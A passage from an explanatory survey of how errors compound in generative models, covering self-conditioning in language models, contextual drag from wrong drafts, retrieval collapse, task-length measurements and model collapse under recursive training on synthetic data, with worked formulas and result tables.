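| Uncertainty penalty, one model | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Pessimistic score from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
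| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

At the lowest level, every method except the ordinary model also had 300 new recordings. Giving the ordinary model those recordings, with no other change, reduced its regret to 0.44, so most of the improvement at that level came from better data. With the same data, the uncertainty penalty on one model did no better than the ordinary model at any level, perhaps because the ordinary model's planner already favoured common actions. Part of CURE's lead at the highest level came from generating more videos per action. Without the extra videos, its regret was 0.12.

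The choice of what to record mattered too. In the block-pushing simulation, adding 300 recordings of rare actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 of the usual kind reduced it only to 0.38. Searching more did not make up for a lack of rare actions in the data. When 5% of the examples showed unusual actions, comparing 128 candidate actions instead of 16 cut the best-trained version's regret from 0.39 to 0.18. When only 0.5% of the examples showed them, the ordinary model's regret went from 0.75 to 0.77 with the same increase in candidates.

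When data are scarce, CURE requires trying unfamiliar actions, which may be slow or dangerous on a real robot, and then retraining the models. In the block-pushing simulation, it approved only 4% of decisions at the lowest level and 37% at the highest. Its guarantee for a single decision covers only alternatives with enough data and depends on estimates of model error and of how often each action occurs. In the tests on real video, a separate model scored actions the robot had never taken, so those results also depend on that model's accuracy.

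## Language models that read their own output

A language model can drift into unfamiliar conditions without a planner's search, because its output becomes part of its next input. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from its context, which is the text so far. Each new token joins the context before the model predicts again, so generation is a rollout whose state is the growing text.

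When a language model works as an agent, using tools such as a web browser, the context also contains its record of the environment and of its own actions. If an agent repairing a program wrongly notes that all the tests passed, it may rely on that note and build new features on broken code. Most weather emulators pass only the latest one or two states to the next step, whereas a language model's context keeps old mistakes word for word. These mistakes can mislead every later step, but the model can also reread and correct them.

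### The argument that errors must compound

If each step is right with probability p and a single mistake ruins the result, n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs.

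The same formula gives a more hopeful result when accuracy is already high. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

The longest task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success, H, is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

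Both results assume that errors are independent, that every step matters equally and that nothing repairs a mistake.

### Repairs and unequal steps

Suppose a process has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and once off course, a 20% chance of returning at each step. In the long run it leaves and returns equally often. If A is the share of time it spends on course, then 0.01A = 0.2(1 − A), so A is about 95%. The chance of staying on course for 100 steps in a row is still only about 37%, but that matters less if only the final state counts.

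Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If 0.1% of steps contain one, the chance of avoiding them all is 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. Repairing other mistakes therefore slows the exponential decline in the chance of success but may not end it.

Arbuzov and colleagues mainly dispute the assumption that all steps matter equally. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. Grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. They therefore use two error rates:

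P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate e_key, and the others have a much lower rate, e_non. How quickly reliability falls depends on how k grows with n. The table assumes an error rate of 1% for key tokens and 0% for the others.

| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in a text of 10,000 | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
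| always 9% of the text | 900 | 0.01% |
| as the square root of the length | 100 | 37% |
| stops at 20 | 20 | 82% |

Their conclusion that decay is much slower than exponential holds only if one of the lower rows applies. The measured 9% is a share of the text, and if that share were the same at every length, the first row would apply. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k grows more slowly than the text, but they call their account a synthesis and did not fit it to data.

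They also cite majority voting, in which a model solves a problem several times and returns the most common answer. This raised accuracy on a set of school maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. But voting can work even if errors compound as LeCun described. If 37% of attempts are right and the wrong ones are spread across many answers, the right answer is still the most common.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

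Errors may also depend on one another in a way that makes long outputs worse. Suppose the error rate at each step is e plus c times the share of past steps that were wrong. When that share settles at a value x, the error rate must equal it, so x = e + cx and

x = e/(1 − c)

With e = 1%, the share settles at 2% if c is 0.5, at 10% if c is 0.9 and at 50% if c is 0.98. When c is close to 1, a slightly stronger influence from past errors raises the share a lot.

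Reaching the final value can take a long time, because each new step changes the share of past errors less than the one before. The distance from the final value shrinks in proportion to n^−(1−c). Halving it takes a run four times as long if c is 0.5, but about 1,000 times as long if c is 0.9. A short test could therefore miss most of the rise.

### Running totals with planted mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested for this kind of feedback with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

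All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best one had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models completed more turns before their first mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

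The fall in accuracy could come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was entirely correct, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, but this loss shrank with model size and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Wrong totals lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. This may happen because training rewards a model for continuing text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation after many wrong ones.

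Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to do so. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. Asking a model without this training to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their old totals helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context. The Qwen3 reasoning models made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

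Gemma3 12B also kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. In the formula above, shortening the record would not change the final error rate, because only the share of errors matters. But if each visible mistake adds a fixed amount b to the error rate, a record of N turns gives c = bN. With b = 0.01 and e = 1%, the error rate settles at 10% with 90 visible turns and at 1.1% with 10. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from hiding mistakes, since a shorter context also reduces the harm from length itself. A shorter context also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. It could easily make an agent perform worse if the agent forgot which files it had changed.

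Evidence from more realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. An agent that repeats a mistake may instead lack the ability to do better, and these records are not enough to rule that out.

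### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Reasoning gave less protection in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 reasoning models on eight sets of problems in maths, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles. The researchers chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time, and put one or two wrong solutions in the context. Although the models were told to check each solution before solving the problem, their accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points.

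The table gives accuracy on 21 problems from a 2025 maths competition, with 16 attempts at each. The last two columns are for runs in which the model first tried to clean up the draft, either by revising it or by planning a solution from scratch and keeping only the parts of the draft that seemed correct and useful.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft revised | Draft filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
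| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | not tested | not tested |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% | 74% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 69% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 49% | 43% |

The two methods of cleaning up the draft often recovered much of the lost performance and sometimes raised it above its original level, but neither did so reliably across models and tasks, and both at least doubled the computation. The three proprietary models were much more robust. Cheng and colleagues tested them only on the four maths sets, and with one wrong draft, none lost more than about 6 points on any set.

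The drafts affected how the models solved problems as well as how often they succeeded. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Each answer can be written as a tree of operations, and the difference between two answers is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, the models' answers were closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not.

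Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy on most tasks. When Cheng and colleagues looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than without a draft. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one maths set, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft. On another, it rose only from 18.8% to 20.7%. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

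These results are compatible with the finding that reasoning protected models in the running-total task. The models in that task could ignore their earlier answers, and apparently did, whereas Cheng and colleagues told theirs to examine a complete draft solution to the same problem they had to solve. Most of these drafts came from other models, so the main test shows the effect of wrong text in general. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly tried to improve its own previous solution, and its accuracy gradually declined. A majority vote over independent attempts became more accurate with more attempts.

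### Retrieving documents that the model wrote

Starting a new conversation clears the context, but a model's output can still return through the web. Many AI systems search for relevant pages and add them to the context before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated a system that retrieves articles it wrote itself. Unlike training on generated text, this process never changes the model's weights.

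In each round, a model answered a question ten times using the same web pages, then expanded one of the answers into an article. In one version of the simulation, the article replaced one of the original pages. In another, it joined a pool from which a search tool chose passages for the next round. A third version replaced all the pages at once with articles based on the ten answers. For questions such as which video games are best, Druck and Smith counted a run as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. For more general questions, every pair of answers they sampled had to be paraphrases of each other.

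Of 1,528 runs, 79.6% ended in collapse. In the largest test, which used the search tool and 742 questions, the share of collapsed questions rose from 7% in the first round to 74% in the last. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed the effect, which did not occur in a control without self-written articles.

One question was about the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, some names appeared in all ten answers and others in only a few. After five rounds, every name appeared in either all ten answers or none. Nine runs ended with different lists, so the process has several possible end states, and which one it reaches depends partly on chance. A name that appears in two of ten answers has an 80% chance of being absent from the next article, and once it is missing from the pages, it is less likely to return.

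The models also cited their own articles at a higher rate, 39%, compared with 9% for the original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7% for those it classified as human-written. The models' articles answered the question more directly, which explains part of the difference. Among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited 38% of their own and 13% of the other pages. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the content or the style of the models' articles led to the higher rate.

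Collapse would probably be slower on the real web than in the simulations, because no new pages by other authors appeared during a run. Agreement is harmful, though not an error in itself, because the answers no longer reflect the range of views in the original pages, and a user who asks again to check an answer will get the same one.

### Task length as evidence

If errors always compounded at the rate in LeCun's example, language models would rarely complete long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced a way to measure the length of tasks they can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On a stricter version of METR's chart, which requires 80% success, that length rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for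 Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In a METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Suppose a four-hour task has one crucial step for each minute of human work, or 240 steps. With 99% accuracy per step and no repairs, a model would succeed about 9% of the time. To succeed 80% of the time without repairs, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step. For METR's tasks, then, errors must be rarer than 1%, fewer steps must be crucial, or the models must repair some of their mistakes, but the result does not show which.

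An 80% success rate on four-hour tasks is also compatible with compounding errors, if the error rate is lower. If errors compounded at a constant rate, the model would have a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 12 hours and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 11 minutes.

Success rates at different task lengths are a better test, because if errors compound at a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the estimate for four to eight hours was 35%, so success fell more slowly with length than simple compounding predicts. The agents repairing their own errors could explain this, but so could a mixture of easy and hard tasks, because the easy ones would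 keep the average up at greater lengths even if errors compounded within every task. Success did vary by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

OpenAI's figures are also much lower than METR's. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks, because an expert who already knows a project works faster than a skilled newcomer. The kind of task matters too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of how its original tasks differed from real work. A program could score all of them, none involved other agents, and few penalized single mistakes.

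Those conditions make repair easier. A failed software test gives an agent information from outside its own output, much as a new observation corrects a robot's world model. METR's update added more open-ended work, where such checks are scarce, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Poor judgement on a single step could also produce these results, so they are not evidence that errors compounded.

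## Retraining generative models on generated data

Retrieval can narrow a language model's answers without changing its weights. When developers train a new model on an earlier model's text or images, the earlier model's errors enter the new weights and can pass to every later generation. Some developers do this deliberately to get more training data, and others do it by accident because the web pages they collect contain more and more generated text.

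### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The normal distribution, or bell curve, is one of the simplest generative models. It has two parameters, a mean μ and a variance σ². Each generation of retraining draws n samples from the previous distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The new mean is the sample average x̄, and the new variance is the average squared distance of the samples from x̄.

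The new variance is slightly too small on average, because x̄ lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. An identity gives the size of the effect:

Σ(xᵢ − μ)² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² + n(x̄ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ² and the last term averages σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ² for the remaining term. Dividing by n gives

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n)σ²

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, it falls to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow raise this average, and half of all runs fall below about 13%.

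The mean also drifts, because each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount with variance σ²/n and nothing corrects these errors. After t generations, the expected squared distance from the original mean is the original variance times 1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ, which equals the variance the model has lost on average. After 100 generations, the mean is typically 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started.

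Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, but the fitted variance still collapses to zero, according to a proof by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that is restated in *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024). Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance.

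*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that the drifting mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the loss of information. This loss is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how poorly one distribution accounts for samples from another. For a bell curve, the errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2n) to the divergence per generation. The paper also proves that no method of estimation can do fundamentally better without outside help.

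Real data can provide that help. Let each generation train on 90 samples from the previous model and 10 new samples from the real distribution, which has a variance of 1. Ignoring any difference between the two means, the variance V changes to

V′ = 0.99(0.9V + 0.1)

The variance settles where V′ = V, at 0.099/0.109, or about 91% of its original value. In practice, the fresh and generated samples have slightly different means, which adds to the spread of the combined data and raises the figure to about 95%. If that difference is ignored, the variance settles near m/(m + 1), where m is the number of fresh samples, and this number matters much more than their share of the data. Ten fresh samples preserve about 91% of the variance whether they are mixed with 90 generated samples or 9,990.

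### Why rare events vanish first

A shrinking variance affects rare events most. In the original distribution, a value more than three standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 370 samples. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, a value that far out occurs about once in 1.4 million samples, even if the mean has not moved. Values more than one original standard deviation from the mean fall only from 32% of samples to 10%.

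Sampling can also remove a rare event completely. An event with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, compared with 0.003% for an event with a 10% probability. If the next model copies the frequencies in its data, it assigns the absent event a probability of zero, and the event can never return. Names disappeared from Druck and Smith's retrieved articles in much the same way.

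An event's frequency does not tend to rise or fall on average, but it stops changing only at 0% or 100%. An event that starts at 1% therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the model's only output. Tests of average quality can miss the early losses because these affect few cases.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with their *Nature* paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguished early collapse, when a model loses the rare parts of the distribution, from late collapse, when its output has lost most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data. In one run, a ninth-generation language model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

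Their main experiments replaced each generation's training data with the previous model's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that new data are usually added to the old data instead, because the existing web remains when a new model appears. They used linear regression to compare replacing the data with adding to it, building on earlier work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues.

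Each generation there fits a set of coefficients w to T examples, using labels that the previous model produced with some random noise. Let w* be the true coefficients and eᵢ the error that the noise in generation i would cause in a fit to that generation's data alone. These errors are independent, average zero and have the same expected squared size s². If new data replace the old, every model inherits the previous model's error and adds its own:

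wₙ = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The expected squared error is ns², so it grows without limit.

If data accumulate, generation n trains on n batches of equal size. A fit to the first n − 1 batches would give the previous model, wₙ₋₁, and a fit to the newest batch alone would give wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. The fit to all the data averages these, with a weight of 1/n on the newest batch:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n

The new error counts for only 1/n of its size, and so for 1/n² once squared. Adding up all the generations gives

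expected squared error = s²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < s² · π²/6

However many generations follow, the expected squared error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first model, which trained only on real data, because the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, or about 1.64.

Accumulation also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered another case, where generation n trains only on new synthetic data, but on n times as much. The squared error grows roughly like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which increases without limit. The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

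| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger sets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Synthetic sets that grow a little faster than those in the middle column would keep the error bounded even without the old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats retraining as a random walk and derives how large the synthetic samples must be to prevent collapse in a broad class of models. It also finds that a large bias in the fitting method makes collapse start much sooner.

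The bell curve benefits from accumulation as well. Kazdan and colleagues proved that its expected variance then settles at

sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

times the original, where n is the number of samples added per generation. For n = 100 this is 98%, compared with zero in the long run under replacement. The formula is the product of the factors 1 − 1/(ni²) over all generations i, so the same 1/i² that bounds the regression error also protects the variance.

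### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. The error on real stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on purely synthetic sets that grew to the same size as the accumulated sets still got worse, though more slowly. A diffusion model of molecules also kept a roughly constant error when data accumulated.

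Accumulation was less effective for a variational autoencoder trained on photographs of faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces it generated varied in broad features such as gender but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation when they fine-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They also tested a compromise for developers who can't afford ever larger training runs. All the data are kept, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. This produced more error than full accumulation but less than replacement, and the error usually levelled off. A small amount of synthetic data reduced the error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased it when real data were plentiful.

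### One result under four definitions

Some of the disagreement about model collapse arises because researchers define the term differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as collapse. Kazdan and colleagues require performance to deteriorate until the model is useless. They also cite a definition based on scaling laws, which describe how error falls as data increase. Under that definition, a model collapses if synthetic data make the scaling curve worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes collapse as a gradual loss of information about the real distribution.

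The regression with accumulated data gets a different verdict depending on the definition:

| Definition of collapse | Verdict on the regression |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | no collapse, since it stops at 1.64 times the starting value |
| Model becomes useless | no collapse, if the first model was useful |
| Model loses information about the real distribution | mild collapse |
| Data reduce error less than real data would | collapse, since the same amount of real data would have brought the error close to zero |

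The claims that accumulation prevents collapse and that synthetic data damage models are therefore compatible. For a developer deciding whether to add synthetic data, the last definition is the most demanding, because it compares the result with what real data would have achieved. That comparison can be irrelevant if no more real data are available.

### When keeping the old data is not enough

Accumulation dilutes each new error, but errors in the same direction still add up. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every data point, produces samples slightly more spread out than its data. If each bell curve has variance h², replacement adds h² to the variance in every generation, while accumulation adds only h²/2, then h²/3, then h²/4. The sum of these smaller amounts still grows without limit, so the distribution keeps spreading, though very slowly. Making the bell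 curves narrower as the data grow prevents this unlimited spread. Kazdan and colleagues likewise found that the error can slowly diverge under accumulation unless the width is chosen carefully.

*When Models Don't Collapse* (Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir, 2025) proves that, for maximum likelihood, adding generated data to the existing training data instead of replacing it prevents collapse if the family of models meets regularity conditions similar to those in standard proofs that maximum likelihood works. Without such conditions, a model can collapse quickly even though all the real data remain in its training set.

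Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a related condition, recursive stability, in *A Theoretical Perspective*. Learning theorists have long measured how much a fitted model changes when one training example is replaced, and recursive stability extends this idea to a chain of retrained models. Fu and colleagues use it to show that both the architecture and the ratio of real to synthetic data affect whether a chain succeeds. For transformers that learn from examples in their context, they show that a constant share of real data is enough for convergence.

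The error recursion for rollouts gives a rough idea of how architecture and data together affect error over repeated retraining. Suppose retraining multiplies an inherited error by L and adds a new error d, and a share α of the data is fresh. The next generation's error is at most (1 − α)L times the previous error, plus d. With L = 1.05, this bound grows without limit unless more than about 5% of the data is fresh. With L = 1 and 10% fresh data, it levels off at 10d.

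### Constant and decaying shares of real data

*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* compares keeping the share of real data constant across generations with gradually reducing it. It proves that gradually reducing the share eventually fails. In its normal-distribution model, the constant share also does better when both schedules use the same total amount of real data. Experiments with variational autoencoders, diffusion models and GPT-2 supported the predictions.

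This seems to conflict with the results on accumulation, where the error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls as 1/n. The likely explanation is that the synthetic data differ between the two cases. In the bell curve example with 90 generated samples and 10 real ones, all the generated samples come from the latest model. The variance, m/(m + 1), falls towards zero as the number of fresh samples, m, does. An accumulated pool also contains the output of all the earlier models, so a new batch can move the pool's average by only 1/n of the new error. Older synthetic data, generated before much error had built up, therefore help limit drift, as the real data do.

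### How much human data a proof requires

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (September 2026) derived a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. Their model chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, and its training pool grows by a constant mix of human and synthetic examples. They also include the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely outputs when below 1 and spread its choices more evenly when above 1.

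Temperature can cause collapse without any sampling error. At a temperature of 0.5, a model squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one of two outcomes starts at 60% and each generation learns only from the last, its share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% in three generations. In the growing pool that Marchi and colleagues study, that share settles at 61% if 90% of the data is human, 75% if half is, and 96% if 10% is. In the story experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacing the data each generation raised the error faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

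An earlier analysis used the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities, which becomes misleading when there are many outcomes. For example, if one distribution is spread evenly over the first half of 10,000 outcomes and another over the second half, they do not overlap, but the distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues instead used the Fisher–Rao distance, which is at its maximum for any two distributions that do not overlap, regardless of the number of outcomes. They concluded that stability requires more human data than the earlier analysis implied.

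At a temperature of 1 with perfectly accurate training, their condition requires more than 2/δ² human examples for every synthetic one, where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome. For ten equally likely outcomes, that is more than 200 to one. Yet in this same case, the model returns to the human distribution under their equation with any constant positive ratio of human to synthetic data, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.

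### The distribution at the end of the loop

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) works out where repeated retraining on generated data eventually leads a diffusion model. These models generate images by removing noise, and developers usually stop just before all the noise is gone because the calculation becomes unstable at that point. Every sample therefore keeps a little noise, even if the network has learned its task perfectly.

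Suppose each generation trains on a share α of fresh data and a share 1 − α of the latest model's samples. Some of what the model learns from has been through the process once, some twice, and so on. Writing Sₖ for the real distribution after k rounds of added noise, the loop converges to

αS₁ + α(1 − α)S₂ + α(1 − α)²S₃ + …

With 10% fresh data, the average number of rounds is ten. If the real distribution has two separate peaks, they gradually merge in the later terms, so the valley between them fills up.

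Fine structure suffers most. Khelifa and colleagues split a distribution into features of increasing degree, each describing a finer departure from a standard bell curve. One round multiplies a feature of degree k by q = e^(−kt₀/2), where t₀ is the stopping time. Adding up the series above, the share that survives in the end is

αq/(1 − (1 − α)q)

With t₀ = 0.1 and 10% fresh data, features of degree 2, which include the variance, keep 49% of their size, and those of degree 10 keep 13%. With training on real data only, they would keep 90% and 61%. Developers normally stop at a much smaller t₀, so the loss is usually smaller in practice.

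More fresh data reduce the damage but do not remove it. Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping a little later in each generation, and prove that the loop converges to the real distribution if the stopping time t₀ shrinks to zero and there are no other errors. Instability near the end limits how late developers can stop.

Khelifa and colleagues also retrained diffusion models for eight generations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The models moved towards the predicted limit, faster with more fresh data, but levelled off before reaching it. The images lost fine detail, which they attribute to errors in the learned sampler, since leftover noise would add fine detail rather than remove it. The exact theory therefore explains one cause of collapse, but perhaps not the most noticeable one.

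### Selection as another anchor

A developer who has no fresh data can still choose which generated examples to keep. Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, and a check accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted programs, 56% are correct. If a model trained on them also writes correct programs 56% of the time, applying the same check to its output raises the share to 79%. A check that accepted 60% of both the correct and the wrong programs from the original model would leave the share at 30%, even though it rejected 40% of them.

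The improvement comes from information that the check provides. The check can provide it even when nobody knows the right answer in advance, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this in linear regression, where an outside verifier checks the model's own answers but the model gets no further real answers.

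How much a verifier helps depends on how large the model's error is, how much its answers vary and how strict the verifier is. Suppose the true value is 11 and the model's answers average 10. If the answers are spread evenly between 8 and 12 and the verifier keeps those within 1 of the truth, the remaining answers average 11. If they are spread evenly between 9.5 and 10.5, the remaining answers average only 10.25. A verifier that accepts anything within 5 of the truth keeps every answer in both cases, so the average stays at 10.

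Selecting among a model's outputs cannot restore what the model no longer produces. It may reduce variety further if the selection check accepts only one of several good styles.

### Models that check their own work

A model that could select its own training data would reduce the need for expensive outside checks. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that errors grow exponentially in ordinary recursive training without enough real data. They prove that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its output by its own confidence, even when all the new training data are synthetic.

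Filtering samples by a model's own confidence does not add information about the world. It can help only as far as that confidence distinguishes good samples from bad ones, and this ability has to come from earlier training. The result may be compatible with the ICML paper's proof that collapse is unavoidable without outside intervention, because filtering changes the data that the next model receives and the proof may cover a different procedure.

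Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested external filters and self-review on four code-writing models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. One external filter accepted programs that compiled, meaning Python could parse them. Another rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. For self-review, the model kept either the quarter of its programs it found most predictable or the quarter it rated most strongly as "good" rather than "bad".

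Every model ended far below its starting level. The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks with thorough tests, for the best filter of each kind.

| Model | Start | No filter | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
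| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification, but their results support a weaker conclusion. Three of the four models did best with self-review on this test, and two did best with no filter on a second set of tasks. None of the external filters kept performance stable.

The external filters probably failed because they checked the wrong property. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer. With the compile check, 90% of the programs selected for Qwen2.5-Coder ran, up from 33%, but the model still lost most of its ability to solve problems. Testing each program's output would be a much stronger check, but the main comparison did not include one. The compile check was also less strict than self-review. It rejected only about a tenth of that model's programs, while self-review rejected three quarters.

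When models reviewed their own programs, rating each as good or bad, the ratings rose as the programs got worse. Song and colleagues prove that if a model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, self-review has the same effect as no review. Self-review can fail in this way because the same model writes and reviews, so both change together. An unchanged copy of the original model would not drift, but it would still miss the errors the original missed.

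Adding a small amount of outside data did not prevent the decline. In a separate test, a model kept 36% of its original score with no filter, 25% with a filter that checked whether programs ran, and 18% when 5% of the data were also fresh and verified. Much of the extra testing used single runs, so the order of these results may be partly due to chance. They still show that 5% real data is not enough for every model and training method.

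### A world model that improved over 19 rounds

Recursive training can also improve a model. In *RIWANav*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy and a world model together for a robot that follows written directions through city streets. The world model, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos, predicts eight seconds of video for a proposed path. In each round, the policy proposes several paths from the same position, and a scoring function compares the predicted outcomes. The policy then learns to prefer the better paths, and its new behaviour determines what the world model trains on next.

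The outside information comes from recordings of real journeys. When the policy proposes a path, the system pairs it with the real video that followed in a recording, but only if the proposed and recorded paths are close. It then favours pairs that are unlike the original policy's behaviour or that the world model predicts badly. The world model never trains on its own videos, so the loop changes which real examples it trains on and how often.

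On routes in unfamiliar places, the robot's success rate depended on how the world model was updated:

| World model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never updated | 80.3% |
| Updated on the recorded paths | 78.2% |
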